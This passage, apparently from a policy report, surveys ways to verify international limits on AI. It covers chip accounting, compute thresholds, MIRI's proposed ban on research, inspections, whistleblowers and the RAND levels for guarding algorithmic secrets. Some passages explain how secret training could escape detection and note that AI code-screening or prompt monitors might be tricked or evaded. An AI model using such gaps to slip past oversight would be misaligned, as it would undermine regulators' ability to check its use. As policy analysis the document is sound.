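Inspectors who have found the chips still need to check that the owner is not using them for an undeclared training run. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, which starts from the total chip time available. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. At 500 trillion useful operations a second per chip, a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 27.8 million of those hours. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 70% of the year, only 26.3 million hours are left, which is too few to hide the run. If better algorithms mean the threshold has to be halved to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors have to confirm more than 84%. They also have to add up the unexplained hours across all data centres, because developers can increasingly spread one training run over several sites.

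Inspectors could confirm the hours by repeating some of the work. The operator would keep a log of everything its chips did, and the inspectors would rerun a few entries in a data centre that both sides trusted to see whether the results matched. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another way to test such a log. A device at the edge of the data centre would record a timestamped code for all the data going in and out, and the operator would later have to show that the declared work accounted for the same traffic. Neither method covers undeclared chips.

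Scher and Thiergart consider limiting the connections between chips one of the most promising options if governments need a method soon. Engineers would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry users' questions and the model's answers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could check the cabling without reading any code, and the equipment would need only minor changes.

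Inspectors may also be able to detect training from power use. Parshall cites an October 2026 study by Tom Kimpson and co-authors, who found they could tell training from ordinary use by the rhythm of a data centre's power draw. Scher and Thiergart had doubted that such readings alone would expose training by a government trying to disguise it.

The most ambitious proposal is to put each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that records or restricts what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. Among the experts whose estimates the UN board collected, the most optimistic expected such hardware to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible. Most of the methods for checking chip use still need years of research. Until they are ready, inspectors would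 need more access to the buildings, which would expose more secrets. Koopmanschap and Barten note that, as a last resort, inspectors can have the power cut off, which is reliable but also stops all legitimate work.

### The threshold as a warning

People who favour monitoring chips mostly concede that compute is a poor measure of danger. Daley describes the compute threshold as "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself". *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats it as a filter for models that regulators should examine more closely by other means.

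This answer works well for an agreement that only requires declarations. If a harmless run crosses the line, its developer loses some time on paperwork and tests, so negotiators can set the line low and accept many false alarms. It works less well for a ban, because each false alarm then stops useful work. It also does nothing about a dangerous system whose training stays below the line, and better algorithms will make such systems more common. Daley points out that if inspectors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

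### Lowering the threshold

The usual remedy is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends building in a mechanism for this. If negotiators agreed on a schedule in advance, they could avoid a political fight over every change, such as the IAEA faces with its significant quantities. But discoveries do not arrive on schedule, so a cautious timetable would burden harmless work for years, and a relaxed one could be out of date after a single important insight.

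Proposed thresholds for banning training runs already differ by a factor of 1,000. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and one that would ban them above 10²⁵. The MIRI draft would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²².

Suppose the threshold started at 10²⁶ FLOP and fell threefold a year. It would reach 10²⁵ after about two years and 10²² after a little more than eight. A single advanced chip can perform 10²² operations in under eight months. Inspectors would then be looking for individual chips rather than data centres, probably including the graphics cards in gaming computers, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis and which Baker assumes are harmless when estimating costs. Registering and inspecting computers in private homes would be very different from visiting a few thousand industrial sites.

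Koopmanschap and Barten find that the search for hidden sites would fail before the other parts of the system. A registry that follows every advanced chip from the factory works equally well at any threshold, as does monitoring chips whose locations are known, although both become more expensive as more owners come under the rules. This is a strong argument for registering chips early, while a group of chips still has to be large to be dangerous. The finding is less reassuring about the million or so chips that may never enter the registry, since each becomes more useful as algorithms improve.

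*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that a country violating the limits could develop a new method on a small secret cluster, then want a large, declared one to get the full benefit. Inspectors reviewing training on the declared cluster would have a chance to notice the method. They would lose that chance once the method was efficient enough for the secret cluster alone.

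### How much time a limit buys

Supporters also argue that a limit is worth having even if it will not last. According to the UN board, the compute used to train leading systems has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, which is fourfold growth a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and a thousandfold increase takes a little under three years. If training compute were frozen, the same increase would take a little over six years. The limit would therefore give governments and developers about three and a half more years to work on safety and prepare defences. The delay would be shorter if algorithms improved faster.

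The estimates of how well inspections would work depend on the same pace. Parshall gives inspectors two years to find a hidden run because of a rule for the longest run worth starting:

T = 1 / (g₁ + g₂ + g₃)

Here g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. If a run takes longer than T, a rival who starts later with better chips and methods will overtake it. Parshall assumes growth rates of 6%, 50% and 3% under an agreement, which make T about two years. Today's rates make it four and a half months. A developer who had to finish that quickly would need more chips at once and so would be easier to catch, but the compute needed for a dangerous run would also be falling faster. The 50% figure comes from an analysis of a regime like MIRI's, which would restrict research as well as chips. Under an agreement that leaves ideas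 alone, algorithmic progress might not slow that much, although a shortage of chips might slow research somewhat.

### Compute spent in use

A threshold on training also misses the gains that Daley expects from using more compute to run a finished model. Developers can let the model reason for longer, have it try a problem many times, or run many copies together. The limit on connections between chips would not stop them, because it is designed to let models keep answering questions.

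Counting chips still helps here, because models need chips to run as well as to train. A government that knew a rival had 50,000 chips could roughly estimate the maximum number of copies the rival could run. But it would not know whether the copies were writing advertisements or attacking computer networks. To find out, inspectors would have to monitor how models are used as well as how they are trained. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult because it only works if every copy is running in a known location.

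Some proposals limit the speed of computing as well as the total. Two in Koopmanschap and Barten's list would cap an installation at 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ operations a second. The lower cap equals about 10,000 H100s at their full rated speed. These caps would cover heavy use of models as well as training, and inspectors could check them by counting chips. They would also restrict the large data centres that serve ordinary customers, so companies would have much more reason to oppose them than a rule about a few giant training runs.

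### Agreements so far

No agreement in force verifies how any country trains AI. The most recent multinational declaration is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron announced on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text and lists the signatories: nine governments, including those of France, Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developers promise to support outside evaluation of their models "where appropriate" and to build in ways to shut a model down, even during training. All the signatories promise to share information about serious incidents. The declaration calls progress on verification urgent, but sets no compute threshold and grants no right to inspect data centres.

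Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. An agreement on chips would depend most on the United States and China. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two countries would begin talks on AI by November. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen that month, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

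Researchers from the US and China are working on the details together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn an agreement's goals into specific claims that each side could check. They think some of the available methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both governments would accept will take more research and testing.

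## The view that AI research itself should be restricted and inspected

A limit on chips works only while dangerous systems need many of them, so MIRI wants governments to restrict research as well. Its November 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues, is the most complete proposal of this kind. Governments would make it illegal under the treaty to pursue certain ideas, and inspectors would check compliance, which nuclear treaties mostly avoided.

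### The aim of the agreement

Artificial superintelligence is AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. Scher and his co-authors think that building it with today's methods would probably lead to human extinction, because nobody knows how to give such a system goals that are safe for people. They want governments to stop anyone from building it until researchers have solved that problem, which could take decades. They also argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, so readers can accept the case for one without being as pessimistic as they are.

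The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each had a veto, and a technical body would handle the details. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Developers would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, but further training of them would be limited to 10²³ FLOP. Governments can't take back the many models that are already public, but they could stop anyone from improving them very much.

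MIRI concedes that no government is ready to sign its proposed agreement. Its *Summary* of the agreement describes a gradual route that would start with the two countries promising not to attack critical infrastructure with AI. They would then exchange information about their most capable systems, notify each other of large training runs, and jointly test inspection methods. Binding limits on training and research would come last.

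### Why the authors would not rely on chips

The authors assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP would match one of today's 10²⁴ FLOP runs in a little over four years, and 16 H100s could finish a 10²² FLOP run in about a week. The authors doubt that inspectors could enforce a threshold low enough to cover consumers' computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

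They also worry about sudden jumps in progress, because inspectors would have little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of progress. Researchers might also find an approach quite unlike today's machine learning that needs far fewer chips. Inspectors could then learn little from counting chips about who could build a dangerous system.

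The case for restricting research depends on how long the halt has to last. A limit on chips can work for three or four years despite some algorithmic progress, but in a halt of several decades, even slow improvement in algorithms would eventually make the limit ineffective.

### What counts as Restricted Research

The agreement uses the term Restricted Research for the work it covers. MIRI has published two versions of the definition. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that makes the case for a halt, carries a draft treaty whose *Article VIII* lists five categories:

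- improvements to the methods for creating leading models, if they make the models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop or use
- ways to train a model across scattered sites or on consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Scattered training is on the list because it could undermine the inspections. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent conference papers describes simulations by Robi Rahman, who found that a developer could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP with less than $4 billion of hardware split into groups too small for regulators to track. More efficient chips would also make inspection harder, since a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide.

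The November paper has four categories. It moves other approaches to AI into the general definition, and it restricts new training methods only if they would "significantly" raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed. This narrower wording would leave more ordinary research unrestricted, but it fits poorly with the authors' worry about steady progress. Ten methods that each saved 12% of compute would together cut the compute needed to less than a third if their effects multiplied, though none is dramatic alone. According to the paper's own commentary, the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train.

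In both versions, a technical body sorts Restricted Research into two classes, controlled and banned. Controlled work could continue if governments monitored it and opened it to international review. Nobody could do banned work or help with it by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The ban also covers work divided between countries. If a company in one country hired someone in a second to operate chips in a third, each government would have to stop the part on its own territory. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar promise, but inspectors don't check it.

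Research on particular applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate models and robots for specific tasks, would remain legal. The limits of that exemption are unclear. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, tested it mainly on translation, a particular application, and other researchers then found that it worked for a wide range of other tasks.

After publishing the agreement, MIRI's team admitted that it had no good working definition of Restricted Research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher's June 2026 follow-up, examines 28 ways to check compliance but deliberately leaves open what governments would prohibit. The methods are therefore hard to judge, because inspectors can't look for banned research until someone has defined it, whereas they can look for large training runs without much interpretation.

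### National agencies and accidental discoveries

Each government would assign an agency to enforce the rules at home. The agency would keep in touch with researchers whose work came close to what was banned, explain what the rules allowed, and impose penalties severe enough to deter violations. Under the proposal, enforcement would start with funding and publication, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Scher expects that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls this estimate informal and speculative, and it depends on whether people believe that governments will enforce the ban.

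A researcher on a permitted project might also accidentally discover something restricted. Someone training a model to read X-rays, for instance, might notice that the same method halved the cost of training a chatbot. Each agency would run a secure system for reporting such discoveries, so that researchers wouldn't have to choose between publishing a dangerous method and hiding it. The agency would share the reports with an international division in which every member government had a representative. Whether the discovery stayed contained would depend on how much technical detail the agency passed on.

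### How many people inspectors would have to watch

Checking on individual researchers is practical only if there are fairly few of them. The MIRI paper estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. This figure is based on the 2,708 contributors listed for six well-known models, rounded up because companies such as Anthropic and xAI publish no comparable figures. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Roughly a million work for the most relevant hardware companies, and several million or even tens of millions know the basics of AI.

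The authors think only a few hundred people may be critical to progress at the frontier. Their evidence is thin. They say this belief is common and cite a 2025 interview with David Luan, who ran an AI laboratory at Amazon. Luan said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a leading model.

A member of MIRI's team has guessed that if the top 500 researchers stopped work, algorithms would improve at about a third of their current rate. The researcher called this an uncertain gut estimate. Even if it is right, watching those 500 people would only slow progress. If efficiency now improves threefold a year, a third of that rate, measured on a logarithmic scale, is roughly 44% a year. The compute needed for a dangerous system would then fall tenfold in a little over six years, compared with about two years today. The guess also doesn't account for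 some of the other 4,500 researchers presumably becoming more skilled as they took over the work.

### Interviews and tracking

Inspectors would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or now worked on similar ones. In the November version, American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's own government could supervise them to prevent misconduct. Inspectors in other fields already have comparable powers. The chemical weapons treaty, for example, lets them question staff at the sites they visit.

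In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) gave the example of someone who leaves an AI company and says their new firm makes a permitted product. An interviewer who knows the field could ask how the product works and compare the answer with what colleagues say. This might well expose a small company with a poor cover story, but it would be much less useful against a government that had prepared its scientists for the questions, particularly if one of its officials was in the room. Scher has also suggested research into better lie detection, while acknowledging that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening.

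Tracking researchers would show where the experts had gone. *Article IX* of the website draft would have inspectors monitor the "employment status and whereabouts" of researchers with relevant experience. The November paper keeps employment but drops whereabouts. If twenty specialists in training methods left different companies in the same month for an unknown employer, inspectors would have a reason to ask questions. Inspectors would probably miss a researcher who kept an ordinary job and helped a secret project in the evenings, or a gifted student who was never tracked. Foreign inspectors would also depend heavily on employment records that the researcher's own government could falsify.

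The agreement cites the International Science and Technology Center as an encouraging precedent for keeping track of scientists by offering them work. Several governments set up the center in 1994, and it found peaceful jobs for former Soviet weapons scientists so that they would be less tempted to sell their skills. MIRI's researchers would like to fund safer jobs for AI developers in the same way. This could be expensive, given what AI companies pay, but it would give those developers a reason to stay in contact with the inspectors.

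### Resident auditors

Some organisations would have auditors working permanently on their premises. OpenAI, for instance, might stop developing new models and only build products from old ones, and the auditors would check that it had done so. The proposal is based on the American nuclear regulator, which keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. They walk around, read the logs and talk to the staff.

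Resident auditors could notice a team with no obvious product, or experiments that did not match the company's declared plans. They would also make it harder for managers to organise large restricted projects, which need meetings, budgets and chips. But they could easily miss an idea that two engineers discussed over dinner. Nuclear inspectors have gauges and written procedures, whereas an auditor at a software company would have to work out what unfamiliar code was for.

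In a follow-up paper, Scher suggests several ways to help inspectors. Companies could register research plans in advance, which would mainly prevent honest mistakes. Five or more employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that no restricted work was under way, though Scher expects these to be ineffective against a highly competent violator. An AI system could also screen all of a company's code and refer suspicious parts to a person. It could cover far more material than auditors could read, but inspectors would need to know that it had run every time and that nobody had tricked it.

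### Whistleblowers

Auditors can't visit a laboratory they don't know exists, so the agreement relies partly on people in or near a secret project to report it. Governments would have to protect them from dismissal and prosecution, treat any confidentiality contract that would stop them from reporting as void, and offer asylum to them and their families. Scher also suggests paying them. The American financial regulator gives informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

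Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most effective ways to find secret projects, and both could start without any new technology. Many people could report a project with hundreds of staff, including builders, electricians and accountants who know nothing about algorithms. Whistleblowing is less likely to expose a group of ten committed people. It would also work unevenly across countries, because a scientist in a police state takes a far greater risk by speaking to foreigners than one in a country with independent courts. A rival government might reasonably worry that a lack of reports from a police state was only weak evidence that it had no secret project.

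### A list of approved techniques

The agreement would also have inspectors check the code that developers run. The technical body would keep a list of approved training methods, which would include the major known ones by default. Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP would submit all the code and data beforehand, and the inspectors would refuse permission if the code used an unlisted method.

A list of permitted techniques is probably the strongest of the research measures. Any unlisted technique would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to find out who invented a method or when, or prove that it was dangerous. The list would also apply at a stage when researchers often need a lot of computing power, since many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones.

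The list would not help with runs below 10²² FLOP, and a study by MIRI's Peter Barnett suggests that researchers developed many past innovations with less compute than that. Better training data might also escape the restrictions, because it is hard to define an improvement in data or to confirm which data someone used. The agreement's definition of methods for creating models also excludes techniques, such as prompting, that leave the weights unchanged.

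The most serious gap is undeclared chips, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for the whole system. A member of MIRI's team has guessed that computing power equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s would go unmonitored. Even 10,000 H100s working together could complete a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three days, though the unmonitored chips would matter much less if scattered among thousands of owners.

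### When AI systems do the research

Most of these methods assume that people do the research. Scher warned in his 2025 talk that if AI systems took over most of it, inspectors would face a much harder problem, because they would have to detect whether anyone anywhere was using a capable model to work on AI development. A secret project would then need chips and a copy of the model, but few if any of the researchers inspectors had been tracking. It would also have fewer employees who might report it.

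AI systems have already begun to take on some of the work of AI research. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. MIRI's 2025 estimates of how many people are critical will become less useful as AI systems take on more of the work.

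Scher points out that constant surveillance of an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than constant surveillance of a person. Inspectors could use software to scan users' prompts and the model's responses for restricted research. AI companies already use similar software to detect other kinds of misuse. But the software would have to run on nearly all the relevant chips, because using a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Users might also disguise the work.

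Governments could also try to prevent models from learning to do AI research. Scher suggests, for example, limiting computer code to 5% of the training data and requiring models to score low on tests of research skill. These limits might be reasonable for new models, though nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability. They can't undo the training of models that already have the skill, so governments would have to keep those models from spreading. Scher doubts that companies could protect them from a well-resourced state. MIRI's researchers cite this as a reason to reach an agreement soon, while inspectors can still concentrate on people.

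### Academic freedom and surveillance

The MIRI authors agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they defend it as the only way to stop progress that a limit on chips would miss. In his talk, Scher said that a ban on AI research was "only a little crazy", because governments already forbid some research, such as the development of biological weapons. He also cited the born-secret rule for nuclear weapon designs, though he accepted that its constitutionality is unsettled.

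These precedents show that governments are willing to ban research, but they only partly match the case of AI. Weapons work is a small and fairly distinct part of biology and physics, whereas a large part of AI research is making general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train. The authors say the ban may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". A ban on teaching and publishing would also make it harder for outside scientists to point out that the inspectors had drawn the boundary in the wrong place.

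Surveillance through interviews, employment checks and monitoring software would also affect thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. Scher warns in a follow-up paper that governments could use such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. When he discussed freedom of movement, he compared AI researchers with intelligence and military staff, whom the United States already tries to prevent from defecting. Unlike most AI researchers, however, those employees accepted restrictions when they took the job.

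The defence of the agreement is that freedom would be in more danger without it. If one company built a superintelligence that it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power. The proposal is also to keep the new powers narrow, publish how governments use them and put them under the control of several countries. The strength of this defence depends largely on whether superintelligence is close. Someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a distant danger, and would have good reason to prefer a limit on chips.

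### Vague boundaries

Lawmakers have already faced the problem of definition. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published in September, describes bills in the United States and Britain. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban any system with a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such characteristics, including the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it.

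Del Schlangen argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that this would outlaw systems companies already use, because the sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can automate research. He also objected that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The bill applies to AI systems, and a rule about research would be even harder to write, because nobody knows what an experiment will show before running it.

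MIRI's solution is to let officials adjust the boundary over time. Researchers could ask the international division whether a project was legal, and the division could revise the categories as the field changed. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could expand them immediately for thirty days, after which the council would have to approve the change. This would help researchers who wanted advice before starting a project, but it would also give a small group of officials power over a whole science. Each of the two governments overseeing those officials would be under pressure from its own AI companies to keep the rules loose.

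### Countries outside the agreement

A ban that covered only some countries would leave others free to continue. The authors estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Members would respond to countries that refuse to join mainly by ending exports to them of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Countries that joined could keep using AI chips under supervision. A government that still tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on its data centres. China, the United States and their close allies already control most of the supply of advanced chips, so if they all took part, the export ban could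 hold back an outsider for some time.

It is harder to keep knowledge from outsiders. If only a few hundred people are critical, inspectors have fewer people to watch, but each one who moves abroad matters more. A country outside the agreement could offer them high salaries and the freedom to publish, and its own researchers could keep looking for methods that need fewer chips. MIRI's team thinks a country with little computing power would need many years to overcome its disadvantage this way. If that country published a method, members could leave it off their list of approved techniques, but they could not stop people with undeclared chips from reading about it.

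## The view that algorithms should be kept secret

Supporters of secrecy want laboratories to guard the ideas they develop so that fewer rivals can use them. They prefer this to a ban on research because a company can keep its own methods secret, whereas a ban would need many governments to agree and could not stop outsiders from publishing their findings. Secrecy would be a security policy, with no declarations or inspections between states. Its success would depend on whether companies can keep their secrets and how soon others have the same ideas.

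### Aschenbrenner's argument

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long online essay that argued for keeping algorithms secret. He thought that by about 2027 American companies might build AI that matched people at most mental work, and that Chinese spies would try to steal it. He wanted the companies to protect both model weights and what he called algorithmic secrets, starting with the secrets. He reasoned that a stolen copy of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, would soon be out of date, but the companies were already inventing the methods that later systems would use.

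Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithmic progress was slightly more than threefold a year, or half an order of magnitude. At that rate, a rival whose methods were two years behind would need ten times the compute to get the same result, and one four years behind would need a hundred times. He thought well-guarded secrets could easily give American companies an advantage of that size. By comparison, he guessed that American export controls on chips perhaps tripled the cost of compute for Chinese companies. He also expected developers to run out of fresh text to train on, after which a rival without new methods would be stuck however many chips it had.

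According to Aschenbrenner, thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, companies did almost no background checks, and staff talked too freely at parties. But he believed only dozens of people at each company needed the key details of any one breakthrough, and that employers could vet and monitor a group that small. As evidence, he cited trading firms that rely on mathematical models, which keep their secrets even though several people had told him they could destroy their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor.

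The comparison with trading firms is encouraging but imperfect. These firms mainly guard against competitors, and they often pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for months. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a rival. Aschenbrenner himself doubted that any company could resist a determined Chinese operation without government help, including security clearances and the threat of prison for leaks.

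He answered the objection that security slows research by arguing that it was better to progress at 90% of the pace and keep the national advantage than to have a rival steal everything. He acknowledged that a company would lose ground to competitors if it alone accepted the delay. He also argued that a lead of one or two years would give the United States time to make powerful systems safe, while a lead of one or two months would force it to rush. A longer lead helps only if the leader spends the time on safety, and its rivals would have little reason to assume that it would.

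Aschenbrenner forecast that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, but the forecast is still hard to judge because successful spies don't announce their thefts. China's DeepSeek released strong models in December 2024 and January 2025. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that these competed with leading American models on several tests after training with about a tenth of the compute. They attribute this at least partly to better algorithms, including distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. DeepSeek could have done all of this without stealing secrets. Its often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million left out earlier experiments, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

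The essay also cites the early history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and most of them resisted. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite would probably work in a reactor, and his group kept the result secret. German physicists then tested graphite that was probably impure, concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Secrecy seems to have helped here, but the case involved one result, a small group of physicists and a rival who made a mistake.

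### How the RAND team studied the problem

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote the most detailed study of how to protect algorithmic insights, a RAND report that adapts an earlier RAND framework for protecting model weights. They consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing, and held longer interviews with eight experts. The experts rated how easily opponents of different strengths could use each method of theft and how well various defences would work. The team compared the two sets of ratings to find security levels that looked too weak or too strict.

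The RAND report's findings are organised expert judgement, supported by a literature search and some real cases. Most participants specialised in security, and the report lists only one with expertise in AI research, so they probably knew more about how spies work than about how much the precautions would harm a laboratory. The RAND team takes no position on which insights companies should protect, and says it is highly contested whether spreading general improvements in AI does more good than harm.

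Some properties of an insight, such as its small size, make it hard both to protect and to declare to an inspector. The RAND team adds that protection is harder when many employees need the insight for their work, so Aschenbrenner's figure of a few dozen people looks optimistic for some methods. An insight is also more attractive to steal if it works on many kinds of model and will stay useful for a long time. Its useful life ends when a better method replaces it or someone else discovers it independently, so a company could spend heavily to guard something that competitors will have in weeks.

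The report lists 44 ways an opponent might obtain an insight. The team took 38 from the earlier study of weights, since many ordinary break-ins would work for either. It added six because insights can travel in conversation, on a screen or in a former employee's memory. The experts worried most about people, including staff who give something away without noticing. They judged some methods feasible even for amateurs, mostly because of careless mistakes by the company.

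### Five levels of security

The RAND framework matches each level of protection to an opponent with a certain amount of time, money and staff. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Opponent it is meant to stop | Opponent's resources | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Secure logins, encrypted disks |
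| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Screening of new staff, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Isolated networks, shielded rooms, controls on travel |
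| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Government-style clearances, no remote work |

Insiders are an exception to the resources shown for level 3, because they have much less money but already have access.

The main defence at the higher levels is to divide the research into compartments, each open only to the people who need it. A spy in one compartment would learn only part of what the company knows. Level 2 does this informally, and level 4 enforces it with encryption and controls built into the operating system. The team believes that many AI companies already meet the first two levels or could do so quickly. It compares level 3 with the precautions that defence contractors take.

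The top two levels would affect researchers' private lives as well as their work. At level 4, employees would have to report certain personal relationships and let the company review their publications. They could work remotely only from approved places, would face strict rules on foreign travel, and would be screened when leaving a secure area. They would also have to take holidays, partly so that colleagues could notice anything odd while they were away. Two people would have to act together to access some insights.

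At level 5, people could work on the most sensitive insights only at approved sites, possibly with living quarters attached. They would need a government clearance or equivalent, and nobody could belong to more than one of the top compartments. The company could make no exceptions, even if its systems failed in the middle of important work. Setting up suitable buildings and vetting procedures could take years. Even then, the team says only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations".

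These rules could slow research considerably, because AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas. Someone working on data might never hear of a training method that would make their work more valuable. The RAND team gives no estimate of the delay, and Aschenbrenner's 10% is an illustration. The size of the slowdown greatly affects how long a lead lasts. Suppose a country has a one-year lead in methods and its rival improves at the pace the leader kept before the restrictions. Even without any theft, the lead would last ten years if security slowed the leader by 10%, but only two years if it halved the leader's pace.

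Participants with backgrounds in intelligence mostly considered shielded rooms and similar measures essential against foreign governments, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that such measures were worth the money. Both groups largely accepted that strong protection against the most capable opponents was necessary and would be expensive. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets would justify the cost.

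### How long methods stay secret

Until about 2022, the leading AI companies published most of their important methods, including the transformer. They have since become much more secretive, but many developers still release open-weight models. Anyone can download these models and study their design, and the developers often explain much of the training.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026) that AI companies have many valuable secrets left. He points out that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, although their developers use less compute and worse data. He adds that distillation probably helps the open-weight models, so the gap in methods may be larger than the gap in performance.

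He also tried to estimate how useful an insider's knowledge is. He imagined choosing between a job at a leading AI company and a crystal ball that showed him everything he would know a certain number of months later. He thought the job would be about as useful for making AI go well as 2.5 months of foresight. The median answer from the AI company employees he asked was similar.

This figure is weak evidence of how quickly a rival could copy a training method. Shlegeris was valuing information about safety, and he ranked algorithms as the least important part of it. He also hears a lot of gossip from people inside the companies, so the job would teach him less than it would teach someone without those contacts. He expects the gap to grow if one company pulls ahead and is under less pressure to release its models.

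Several readers disagreed with him in the comments. One had the impression that companies kept many trade secrets from outside researchers, and that ideas moved much more between companies than to open-weight developers. That commenter could not explain why open models were then so close, and suggested that distillation might matter more than Shlegeris thought, or that the secrets might matter less. Another argued that open models looked closer than they were, because their developers concentrate on coding and similar tasks and are less careful to keep test questions out of the training data. A third agreed with Shlegeris about the secrets, and thought the leading companies were ahead mainly because of their compute.

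Known cases suggest that important secrets often last for months. According to Shlegeris, OpenAI kept its first reasoning model quiet for about ten months before releasing it in September 2024. DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months later. If algorithms improve threefold a year, ten months of exclusive use is equivalent to having about 2.5 times the compute, far less than the tenfold or hundredfold advantage Aschenbrenner hoped for. However, the known cases include only secrets that eventually came out, so they would not include any method that a company has successfully guarded for several years.

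### Staff who change jobs

People carry methods between companies even when nobody intends to leak anything. *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, published by Axios in August 2026, describes several recent moves. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, had left Google for OpenAI the month before, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper had left Google for Anthropic. Lilian Weng had just become the fourth founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year, and was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that improve later ones.

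More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, according to Axios. Apple is suing and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. A contract can forbid an engineer to take files or describe a secret project, but it is much harder to stop the engineer from remembering which experiments failed and avoiding them in the next job.

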